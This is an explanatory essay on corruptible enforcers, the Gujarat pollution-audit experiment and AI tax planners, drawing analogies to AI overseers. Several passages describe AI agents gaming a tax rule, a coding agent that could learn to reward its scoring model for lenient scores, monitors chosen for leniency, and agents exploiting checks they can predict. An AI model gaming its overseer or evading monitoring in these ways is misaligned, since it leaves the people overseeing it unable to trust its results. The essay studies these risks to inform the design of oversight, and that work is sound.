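Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, study a factory pollution inspector who chooses how much effort to put in. They find that raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution. This can happen when the inspector looks for pollution only because of the prospect of bribes. Suppose the inspector considers a visit worth the effort only if it brings in more than 4, half of the factories are dumping waste, and each of those pays a bribe of 10. A visit brings in 5 on average, so the inspector makes it. If a new penalty reduces the inspector's expected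 gain from each bribe by 4, and the bribe stays at 10, a visit brings in only 3. The inspector then stops visiting, and the factories can dump waste without paying anyone.

Mookherjee and Png find bribery an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and recommend eliminating it. The state can instead motivate inspectors with disclosure rewards that outweigh the bribes. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this recommendation assumes that fines can be as large as the state likes. Penalties on the factory may also weaken the inspector's effort, since an inspector has little to find once factories comply. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for AI auditors in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*.

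### Paying by results

Becker and Stigler's second proposal addresses effort directly by making enforcers partners of the victims, with a share of the compensation that offenders pay. An enforcer who keeps the whole fine of 100 would lose money by accepting a smaller bribe, and the factory would not offer a larger one. Bribery then stops even if no one is looking for it, and the enforcer has a strong reason to search for violations.

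Letting enforcers keep the fines may give them too strong a reason to catch offenders. A public agency can set a large fine and check rarely, as Becker advised, but enforcers who keep the fines will search harder when the fine rises. Polinsky and Shavell compare this to overfishing, because each enforcer ignores that catching an offender leaves fewer for the others. Enforcers also neglect work that brings them no personal reward, so a police officer on commission may not share information that would help a colleague make the arrest. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, accept that private enforcement is sometimes better than public enforcement, but in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed. Landes and Posner suggest that the existing division between the two may be about right.

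An enforcer with no competitors has the opposite temptation, which is to monitor too little. If strict monitoring deters every violation, there are no fines to collect, so the enforcer earns more by letting some violations continue. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on delegated monitoring, strengthens Polinsky's earlier argument that enforcers who foresee this loss of revenue may monitor less closely than the state wants.

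### Extortion and framing

Paying enforcers by results also brings back the danger of forged evidence. Polinsky and Shavell use "framing" to mean falsely reporting an innocent person, and "extortion" to mean demanding money in exchange for not doing so.

Extortion and framing both weaken deterrence because they reduce the advantage of obeying the law. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people expect to pay $200 through extortion or framing, breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it. Similarly, deterrence by an AI overseer depends on the difference between its penalties for bad and good work, so a designer who looks only at the penalties for bad work would miss this problem.

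The size of the reward has opposing effects. In Polinsky and Shavell's main numerical example, the fine is $10,000, and anyone the state catches in bribery or framing also pays $10,000. The state detects 10% of bribes. A bribe therefore saves the offender the $10,000 fine, but the offender and the enforcer together face expected penalties of $2,000. The state has to offer the enforcer the $8,000 difference to make reporting worthwhile.

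In the same example, the state detects only 6% of framing. An enforcer who frames someone keeps the reward 94% of the time and pays $10,000 the other 6%, so framing is profitable if the reward exceeds $10,000 × 0.06/0.94, or about $638. Any reward above that makes threats to frame innocent people credible, but preventing bribes takes a reward of at least $8,000.

The best policy in the example is to pay enforcers a reward of $638 and accept that offenders will bribe them. If no one were corrupt, the law would deter everyone whose gain from the offence was below $1,100. Uncontrolled corruption lowers that figure to $539, and the best mix of penalties and rewards raises it to $935. If enforcers are weaker bargainers, so that bribes are smaller, and have fewer chances to frame people, the best reward is instead $9,600. Bribery then stops, but enforcers extort $9,386 from each innocent person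 they can threaten.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should not punish extortion at all. If extortion becomes too risky, an enforcer who can profit from framing will frame the victim instead, and the victim will pay the full fine. They note that punishment could still help in two cases. If enforcers have to work to create opportunities for framing, lower profits from extortion would discourage that work. Some enforcers may also be bluffing, and would do nothing if they could not safely ask for money.

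Better evidence is a more direct solution. If the state in the main example could detect 45% of framing, rewards up to about $8,180 would not make framing worthwhile, and a reward of $8,000 would prevent both framing and bribery. That much checking would cost more than it was worth in the example, but it could be worthwhile where checks are easy, such as when a designer can rerun the failing test an AI overseer reported.

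The wage premium avoids much of the problem. An inspector on a fixed salary earns nothing by reporting an innocent factory and risks losing a valuable job. Both schemes protect against bribes, but the premium also protects against false reports, while payment by results also protects against idleness. Polinsky and Shavell think the drawbacks of rewards help explain why states make little use of them, except by giving officers who catch more offenders better prospects of promotion.

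### Checks that agents can see coming

Becker's condition uses the probability of detection at the moment when the offender decides what to do, which can be quite different from the average frequency of checks. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examine this difference in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). According to the summary in *Blindfold* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, they find that random oversight deters an agent that maximises its own utility only if the agent cannot learn before acting whether a check will follow.

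An inspector visits the factory on one day in ten and the fine is 100, so dumping waste saves 10 and brings an expected fine of 10. If the factory finds out each morning whether the inspector is coming, it can behave on that day and dump waste on the other nine. It then never pays a fine, so raising the fine to a million would change nothing, and the inspection records would show no violations.

A partial warning is less harmful. Suppose the factory can tell on quiet mornings that the chance of a visit is only 4%. The expected fine is then 4, so dumping is profitable. A fine of 250 would deter dumping again, but it would also make the factory willing to pay the inspector more.

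*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), a related theoretical paper, considers a designer who hides from an AI agent whether a task is real or a test. Because the agent is uncertain, it may sometimes reveal during a test that its aims differ from the designer's, and it may also behave well in real tasks because they could be tests.

The inspector usually knows the inspection schedule and can sell a factory advance warning of a visit. The factory can then put everything in order before the inspector arrives, and the inspector can truthfully report no violations. A reward for reporting violations discourages this sale only if the inspector would have expected to find some without the warning.

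The same condition applies to the checks on the inspector. If the state re-examines one case in five at random, a premium of 40 is enough to prevent a bribe of 10. If the inspector can tell which cases the state will re-examine, a bribe in any of the others has no chance of being detected, so no premium is large enough to prevent it.

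## Pollution auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the plants they audited

In many markets, the firm under inspection hires and pays its inspectors, rather than the state, as Becker and Stigler assumed. Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, for example, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which these economists and the state's regulator changed this arrangement for about half of the eligible plants in two industrial regions. Independent engineers repeated many of the auditors' measurements, which let the economists compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution. In this case, the regulator is the designer, the auditor is the overseer,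 and the plant is the overseen agent.

### How strict auditors lose clients

The Gujarat High Court required audits of polluting plants in response to a 1995 lawsuit in which farmers accused the state of failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board can close a plant or have its electricity cut off for violations.

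As safeguards, the court ruled that an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification and that no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant also chose the next auditor, so after three years it only had to find another lenient one.

This arrangement can capture auditors without any bribe. Suppose a strict auditor and a lenient one have ten clients each, and four in ten plants exceed the legal limit. The strict auditor reports its four violators, and all four switch to the lenient auditor. The next year, the strict auditor has six clients and the lenient one has fourteen. Most plants now have a lenient auditor, even though neither auditor has changed its methods and the lenient one has received only its ordinary fee. A strict auditor who expects to lose clients this way also has a reason to become lenient. Plants could also make payment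 depend on what the report said, which left room for ordinary bribery.

The low prices of audits suggest that many auditors did not even take the measurements. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants that stayed in the old system and disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. An auditor who has decided the result in advance can skip the measurements and charge less than an honest competitor. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and hardly examined them.

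### Four changes to the audits

Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one as a control group. The new system differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
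3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a "backcheck", but the engineers did not announce their visits.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

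The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so none of the plants were clients they had to please. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants in the control group, whose auditors did not know that their work might be backchecked.

### Readings just below the limit

The pattern is clearest for particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney gas. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the backchecks were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the backchecks showed that 59% were.

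Bunching below a limit is a warning sign of false reporting, and researchers also look for it in models trained under an audit threshold, but it is not proof. Cleaning up costs money, so plants may do just enough to comply. The industry may also have persuaded the government to set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case, the backcheck readings would also have bunched below the limit, but they did not. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. Hiding good results does not help a plant, so some auditors were probably writing down a safe figure to avoid the cost of measuring.

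Across all pollutants, 56% of backchecks in the control group were within the legal limit. The auditors' readings were within it 28.8 percentage points more often (standard error 2.3 points), so roughly 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. On average, auditors reported 0.304 standard deviations less pollution than the backchecks found. The standard deviation measures how widely the backcheck readings for a pollutant vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, it was 203 milligrams per litre, so a gap of 0.304 standard deviations would be about 62 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

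Honest auditors could have produced some of this gap if plants cleaned up for their visits, but this cannot explain most of it. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day, whereas backchecks came without warning. However, plants in the new system also knew their audit dates, and the gap there was about 70% smaller.

### Effects on reports and on pollution

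| Outcome | Change under the new system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | −23.4 percentage points | 3.9 |
| Auditors' readings relative to backchecks | +0.210 standard deviations | 0.073 |
| Pollution about six months after the last audits | −0.211 standard deviations | 0.099 |
| Pollution readings within the legal limit | +2.7 percentage points | 2.7 |

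The first row means that false reports of compliance fell by 81%, from 28.8 points to about 5. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no report, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues gave more weight to plants that resembled the missing ones, the fall was 19 points, with a standard error of 4.1. Some false reporting continued under the new system: 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

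Nine audit firms worked in both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system (standard error 2.2), so the new system did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms. This is strong evidence of capture, because the economists changed the plants' power over the auditors and the auditors' reports changed with it.

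The evidence on pollution is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in pollution runs from about 0.02 to about 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.114 standard deviations (standard error 0.058). Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

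Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which explains why compliance barely changed. The board rarely threatened to close plants slightly over the limit, but it issued closure warnings or disconnected utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, so accurate reports gave the worst polluters the most reason to clean up. A captured overseer matters less when the designer would have ignored its honest report anyway.

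The economists also tested whether more inspections by the board would help. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), their report to the funder, gives preliminary results. Retired board staff raised the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to about four. The board then cited more of these plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero. The estimates are too uncertain to show that better audits reduced pollution more than extra inspections did.

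### Which change mattered

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much random assignment, the central pool, backchecks or the bonus contributed. The economists also expected the parts to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, backchecks would have to outweigh the business an auditor could win by being lenient. If no one checked the reports, an auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work, or pass some of it back to the plant.

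The higher fee could have acted as a wage premium, but it probably gave auditors little extra to lose, because it was only 21,000 rupees above the average price in the control group and proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit.

The accuracy bonus was the only part of the new system that started later. During the first year, reported pollution at plants in the new system gradually declined. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the control group (standard error 0.092), then declined again. This is what would happen if auditors had still been underreporting pollution and the bonus made them stop.

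But the bonus began at every plant in the new system at once, so the jump could have other causes. The number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27 between the two years. The researchers also showed auditors how the bonus formula scored their first-year readings, and learning that they were being scored may have affected them as much as the money did. There is tentative evidence that being checked matters on its own. In the control group, where accuracy did not affect pay, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently had a backcheck.

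Auditors could also have gamed the bonus formula, which averaged the differences between their readings and the backchecks across several pollutants. An auditor could offset a low reading for one pollutant with a high reading for another. Duflo and colleagues do not report that anyone did this.

### After the experiment

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012, but the changes also needed the High Court's approval. The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, describes software that assigns auditors automatically, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant. A board office order, summarised in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020), shows that the board still planned to assign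 auditors at random for 2020–21.

The board had not introduced the backchecks by 2019. Its officials read the reports themselves, but no one repeated the measurements on site. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that the existing auditors may have used their influence to block the backchecks. If they did, the auditors influenced the designer's decision about how closely to check their work.

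Without backchecks, it is hard to know whether the auditors have remained honest. India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 of their reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, notes that some of the auditors' data did not match the board's inspections or the plants' online monitors. It does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they are not evidence that auditors had gone back to underreporting.

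Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but had changed nothing by 2019. In 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental auditors across India. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for assigning auditors at random and bar them from projects where they have financial or family ties. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to any later government guidelines. Auditors still have the old conflict of interest when a company chooses them and negotiates their fee.

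### AI overseers that people keep or replace

The Gujarat experiment involved no AI systems, so it applies to AI overseers only by analogy. Suppose a company runs a coding agent under a monitor, a second model that can block the agent's actions. The company tries three monitors for a month each, and they block 2%, 5% and 9% of actions. The team responsible for the agent keeps the one that blocks 2%, because the agent finishes the most tasks under it. If 8% of the actions were unsafe, that monitor missed at least three quarters of them.

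Retraining can have the same effect. If developers adjust the monitor whenever users complain that it blocked something, it will become more lenient, because users rarely complain when it allows an unsafe action.

The Gujarat reforms suggest that people whose results do not depend on the agent's output should choose the monitor, and that backchecks should be used to judge monitors. The backchecks have to include actions the monitor allowed. If the 2% of actions that the lenient monitor blocked were all unsafe, reviewing only those would find no mistakes, but a random sample of 200 allowed actions would contain about twelve unsafe ones.

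The analogy with an AI monitor is imperfect in several ways. Audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so they anticipated the consequences. A monitor with fixed weights applies the same rule whoever selected it, unless its prompt or training indicates that leniency is rewarded. Without such a signal, selection pressure works only when developers replace or retrain the monitor. The experiment doesn't measure that slower process, because its best evidence concerns the same firms changing their behaviour.

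The plants also gained from false reports, while other people lived with the polluted air and water. By contrast, a company that uses its own coding agent suffers from the bad code its monitor lets through, so it has some reason to prefer an accurate monitor. That reason is weaker if the harm appears late or falls on a different team, and it may disappear if the company sells the agent and customers bear the harm.

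The engineers in Gujarat could measure pollution with the same instruments and procedures as the auditors. Backchecks would be less conclusive for work that experts disagree about, such as the research proposals in Baig and colleagues' study.

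## The AI Economist and other planners trained to set taxes and incentives

In Gujarat, people wrote and revised the auditors' pay formula. An AI incentive designer learns such a formula by trying different versions and observing how agents respond. In many experiments it sets income taxes, and researchers then call it a planner. The planner is the overseer, and the researchers who choose its objective are the designer.

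The best-known experiments began at the software company Salesforce, where Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained a planner alongside four simulated workers who were also learning (*The AI Economist*, 2020). Their 2021 revision of the paper added larger economies and more tests.

### A simulated economy with a tax planner

The economy is a 25-by-25 grid on which the four agents collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. Building a house earns an agent between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on its skill. An agent's reward rises with its coins, though more slowly as it gets richer, and falls with the effort that every action takes. In the runs without taxes, the agents learned roles that no one had programmed. The less skilled agents gathered materials and sold them, and the most skilled agent bought materials and built houses.

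Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and contains ten tax periods. At the start of a period, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end, the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents. The planner can see how many coins each agent has, but not how skilled it is or how hard it worked.

The planner's main objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything. Suppose two agents have 30 and 10 coins. Equality is 0.5, so the planner scores 0.5 × 40 = 20. Now suppose a tax leaves them with 23 and 13 coins, 4 fewer in total because the richer agent works less. Equality rises to 0.72 and the score to 26, so the tax is better by the planner's objective.

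### Why each side's learning unsettles the other's

Zheng and colleagues call their method two-level reinforcement learning. At the inner level, agents learn how to earn the most reward under the current taxes. At the outer level, the planner learns which taxes maximise its objective, given how agents respond. The agents and the planner learn at the same time. It would be most reliable to let the agents adapt fully to each tax schedule before measuring the result and adjusting the schedule, but that would take far too long.

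Each side then learns from evidence that soon goes out of date because the other side changes. Suppose the planner tries a top rate of 80% on a skilled agent that learned its habits at 20%. At first the agent keeps building, so revenue is high and the planner's training favours the new rate. Over many episodes, the agent learns that building no longer pays, and production collapses. The planner then learns to lower the rate, but this brings no benefit until the agent relearns to build. Random high taxes early in training are especially harmful, because they can make good actions unprofitable and teach agents to do nothing.

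Zheng and colleagues made training more stable by splitting it into two stages. The agents first learn without taxes, while the penalty for effort in their rewards rises gradually to its full level. The planner then joins, and the cap on its tax rates rises from 10% to 100%.

They also used entropy regularisation, which rewards a program for high entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. If a program picks option i with probability p(i), its entropy is −Σ p(i) log p(i). A planner that picks among 21 possible rates with equal probability has an entropy of log 21, or about 3.0, and one that always picks the same rate has an entropy of 0. The entropy bonus starts large, so the planner sets nearly random taxes and the agents learn to respond to many different rates. The bonus then shrinks, and the planner can start to optimise against agents that have already learned to respond to most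 schedules. A smaller bonus remains to stop either side from settling on one behaviour too early.

### Gains over existing tax rules

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, the US federal rates of 2018, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula sets the tax rate at a given income as

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the weight society puts on an extra coin for people above that income, and a is large when few people earn more. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. The more people cut back in response to taxes, the lower the rate should be. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 26%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

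In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the trained planner set almost the same taxes as Saez's formula. It did better than the formula in the economy with ten tax periods. In the 2020 experiments, its score for equality times productivity was 16% higher than under the formula. Compared with no taxes, equality rose by 47% and productivity fell by 11%. In the 2021 experiments, the gain over the formula was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

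The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to taxes does not affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, when a skilled agent faces a higher tax, it buys less wood and stone, so the agents who sell these materials earn less. Ordinary statistical methods gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best when Zheng and colleagues assumed a value of about 3.

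Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the planner's tax schedules on people, who controlled the workers and earned real money. In 51 five-minute episodes with 58 participants, the schedule scored about as high as Saez's formula and higher than having no taxes. The participants often blocked one another's access to resources, which the trained agents had not learned to do. Tests with trained agents may therefore miss strategies that people would use.

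Rawat, an economist, calls the gains "suggestive rather than decisive" in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). The ranking depends on which social objective the researchers choose and on the agents responding to taxes only in ways the simulation allows.

### How the agents gamed the tax

Zheng and colleagues found that, once training had settled, the most skilled agent alternated between high and low incomes across the ten tax periods of an episode. It paid less tax this way than if it had earned its average income in every period.

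Alternating pays when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 in each of two periods pays 40 twice, or 80 in total. If it earns 200 and then nothing, it pays 40 on the first 100 and 10 on the second, or 50 in total. It could arrange this by stocking up on wood and stone in one period and building houses in the next. If the rates rise with income instead, alternating is a mistake:

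| Tax schedule | Tax on 100, then 100 | Tax on 200, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% up to 100, 10% above | 80 | 50 |
| 10% up to 100, 40% above | 20 | 50 |

In the experiments, agents alternated between high and low incomes under Saez's formula and under the trained planner, both of which taxed some high incomes at lower rates than middle ones. In the 2021 version, Zheng and colleagues did not observe this alternation under the US federal rates, which rise with income.

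The other agents bear the cost. In the example, the skilled agent saves 30 in tax. The simulation divides revenue equally among four agents, so each of them, including the skilled one, receives 7.5 less. The skilled agent gains 22.5 overall, and the other three lose 7.5 each. No one produces more, and incomes become less equal, so the planner's score falls.

The planner still outperformed all the alternatives even though the agents were gaming it, but the gaming may still have done harm. Zheng and colleagues measured how much tax the agents saved, but did not report how well the planner would have done if agents had been unable to shift income between periods. In the comparison with Saez's formula, agents were gaming both sets of taxes.

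By the definitions used so far, this is gaming, because the agent exploits a gap in the rule. The rule taxes each period separately, although the objective depends on what agents have accumulated over the whole episode. The gap comes from the form of tax the researchers chose. Taxing average income over several periods would have removed the advantage of alternating, but the planner could only set rates. Someone could object that there is no gap, because the planner learned its rates from agents that were already shifting income and still chose low rates on high incomes. Those rates may be worthwhile if they keep the skilled agent building, but they are only the best the planner could do within that form of tax.

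Steering is harder to rule out. The planner sets new tax rates each period and can see what agents earned in the previous one. If low income in one period led it to set lower rates in the next, an agent could profit from earning less, and training would reinforce this because the agent learns from rewards across the whole episode. Zheng and colleagues did not test for this. Their calculation of the tax saved compares two patterns of income but does not show whether a different pattern would have led the planner to set different rates.

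The agents did not capture the planner in any broad sense either. Its taxes took more from the skilled agent and gave more to the others than any alternative did. The planner served the designer's objective imperfectly, leaving a loophole that one agent used.

### Agents that learn to pay each other

The planner in these experiments learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, which is poorly suited to setting incentives. A tax or payment changes what agents do only after they have learned from it, which may take many episodes. The planner's reward in one episode is therefore a poor measure of the incentives it set in that episode.

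Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, address this problem for agents that can pay one another. Their method, LIO, lets an agent calculate how its payments will change what another agent learns. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the recipient's behaviour, and η for those that determine the payer's payments. Training takes place in two steps:

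1. The recipient learns from its total reward, including the payments. Its numbers change from θ to θ′ = θ + β × f(θ, η), where f is the direction that would increase its reward and β is the size of the step.
2. The agents act again, now using θ′. The payer measures its own reward J from this new behaviour, and adjusts η in the direction (dθ′/dη) × (dJ/dθ′), minus a term for the cost of the payments.

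The factor dθ′/dη is how much a slightly different payment would have changed what the recipient learned, and dJ/dθ′ is how much that change in the recipient's behaviour is worth to the payer. If there are several recipients, the payer multiplies the two factors for each one and adds up the results.

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1. Selfish agents get stuck because neither will pull the lever. Suppose the second agent pulls it half the time, and the first could raise this to 52% after one update by giving it 0.1 more reward per pull. If each percentage point is worth about 0.1 to the first agent, it gains 0.2 and gives up an extra 0.05. Its training therefore raises the reward it gives.

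LIO agents came close to the best possible joint reward, which is 9 in the two-player game and 8 in the three-player game where two players must pull levers. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents that could give rewards sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. LIO agents also did well in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river. One agent learned to clean, and the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

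The payments in Cleanup later became less accurate. Yang and colleagues periodically tested the paying agent on scripted partners, including one that fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. For much of training, the agent paid far more for successful cleaning than for misses, but after 40,000 episodes it paid for misses too. Yang and colleagues think it had probably forgotten the difference because its real partner no longer missed. An overseer that keeps learning from well-behaved agents could lose the ability to recognise bad work in the same way, and agents could then exploit this. One remedy would be to keep some known failures in its training data.

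Yang and colleagues warn that an agent might misuse its incentive function to exploit others, and that no one yet knows how to prevent this. Each LIO agent maximises only its own reward, and other agents cannot refuse the rewards it gives them. The risk appeared in one of their own experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate, but a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating. That pair earned a total of about −3, compared with about −2 when both players cooperated.

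None of these agents oversees another, but the method could also produce the side transfers that Tirole studied. Suppose a coding agent can affect the reward of the model that scores it, and the scoring model is still learning. The same two steps would teach the agent to reward lenient scores, because doing so leads the scoring model to give more of them. This could happen without anyone proposing a deal or the scoring model understanding that there was one. This is an inference from how LIO works, and it assumes that the agent can observe or estimate how the scoring model learns. That may be feasible, since a version of LIO that estimated the other agents' behaviour from their actions also solved Escape Room, though more slowly.

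### A designer that looks one update ahead

The same approach can serve a central incentive designer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2021, call their version MetaGrad. Here η determines the incentives that the program offers to everyone, and W is the social objective. After each agent i has changed its numbers from θᵢ to θᵢ′, the program adjusts η in the direction

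Σᵢ (dθᵢ′/dη) × (dW/dθᵢ′)

minus the cost of the incentives. In words, it works out how each agent's latest learning step would have differed under slightly different incentives, and what that difference would have meant for society. Mathematicians call this differentiating through the agents' learning. It requires access to the agents' internal numbers, or a good model of them.

In an Escape Room with five agents and two levers, the best possible score is about 26. The three agents who leave together earn 30, the two at the levers together lose 2, and the program has to pay those two a total of slightly more than 2 to make this worthwhile. MetaGrad reached about 26, and it also reached the best possible score of about 40 in a game with ten agents and five levers. An incentive designer using ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the random starting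 point Yang and colleagues had used to tune the designer's settings.

On a smaller version of the AI Economist's economy, MetaGrad without staged training also scored higher than the US federal tax rates and Yang and colleagues' reconstruction of the AI Economist. With staged training, it still beat the reconstruction, but its score dropped suddenly in one of four runs. The reconstruction never did better than the US rates in the long run, contrary to what Zheng and colleagues had found. Yang and colleagues used shorter episodes and had to work from the published description, so their result casts some doubt on how easily others can reproduce the original gains but doesn't refute them.

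One of the MetaGrad runs shows the limits of looking only one update ahead. By episode 1,300, the program had learned to tax skilled agents so heavily that everyone ended up with nearly the same income. Its score was high because the agents had not yet adjusted, and a designer who judged it then would have approved the policy. The agents then learned that high earnings were pointless, and production fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900. The program later found taxes under which production recovered.

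### Larger populations, language models and rival governments

Later projects mostly made the economies larger or more realistic. Rawat describes TaxAI, a 2024 simulation with up to 10,000 households, in which households again learned to avoid taxes. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) gave the planner a learned model of the agents. In the AI Economist's economy, this planner produced more equality than a standard method at similar productivity.

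*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both a planner and up to 100 workers, each with a written biography. The models adapted by using a record of earlier choices and results in their prompts, while their weights stayed fixed. The planner's taxes raised social welfare by 93% compared with the US federal rates. A systematic search that started from the planner's solution raised it by 114%.

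The planner needed to wait for workers to adapt, as in the earlier experiments. When it could change taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62% of the best achievable welfare. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90%, and waiting longer made no difference. The workers' average utility, a score that combines income and effort, settled about 120 steps after a tax change, so earlier measurements described workers who were still adjusting.

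Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner each year. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than the other two. The pair influenced who became planner without exploiting a flaw in the tax rules or misleading the planner. But this was only one small run, and the researchers had deliberately given the workers the vote. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell depending on who won.

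*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent extension, has several governments compete for capital and introduces that competition gradually during training. With two governments, its method reduced income inequality by 5.0% and raised output by 4.1%, compared with a standard method in which every agent learns independently. A fixed formula determines how much capital leaves a government whose tax on it is above average, so no household or investor can threaten to leave to get a lower tax. Businesses commonly use such threats to influence real governments.

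### Agents that plan for the planner's next update

The tax-planning experiments do not include the agents that would be most likely to steer an overseer. Agents in the AI Economist count reward over only one episode of ten tax periods, while the planner trains for up to about a million episodes, so the agents' training does not reinforce behavior that steers the planner's later updates. MetaGrad's agents have the same limitation, since they do not account for how the planner will learn, although the planner accounts for how they will.

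In the notation above, a steering agent would add one term to its own learning. If R is the agent's reward and η′ the incentives after the program's next update, the term is (dη′/dθ) × (dR/dη′), which is the effect of the agent's behaviour on the next incentives multiplied by the effect of those incentives on its reward. LIO agents calculate a term of this kind for other agents, but those experiments had no planner to apply it to.

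Agents could lower the tax rate set by Saez's formula by reacting to high taxes more strongly than is in their immediate interest. Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the 30,000 most recent incomes and tax rates in the simulation. If the agents' exaggeration doubled that estimate from 1 to 2, with G at 0.4 and a at 2, the tax rate would fall from 23% to 13%. The agents would lose income while they exaggerated and gain later from lower taxes. One agent could hardly shift an average of 30,000 observations, but all the agents share a single neural network, so a habit one learned would spread to the others.

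Agents can influence a planner without misleading it. If a skilled agent builds less because a high tax makes building unprofitable, the planner correctly learns that the tax is discouraging building and should lower it. But if the agent would still profit from building and stops only to get a lower tax, the planner is misled into thinking that building is unprofitable. The planner cannot easily tell these cases apart because both produce the same data.

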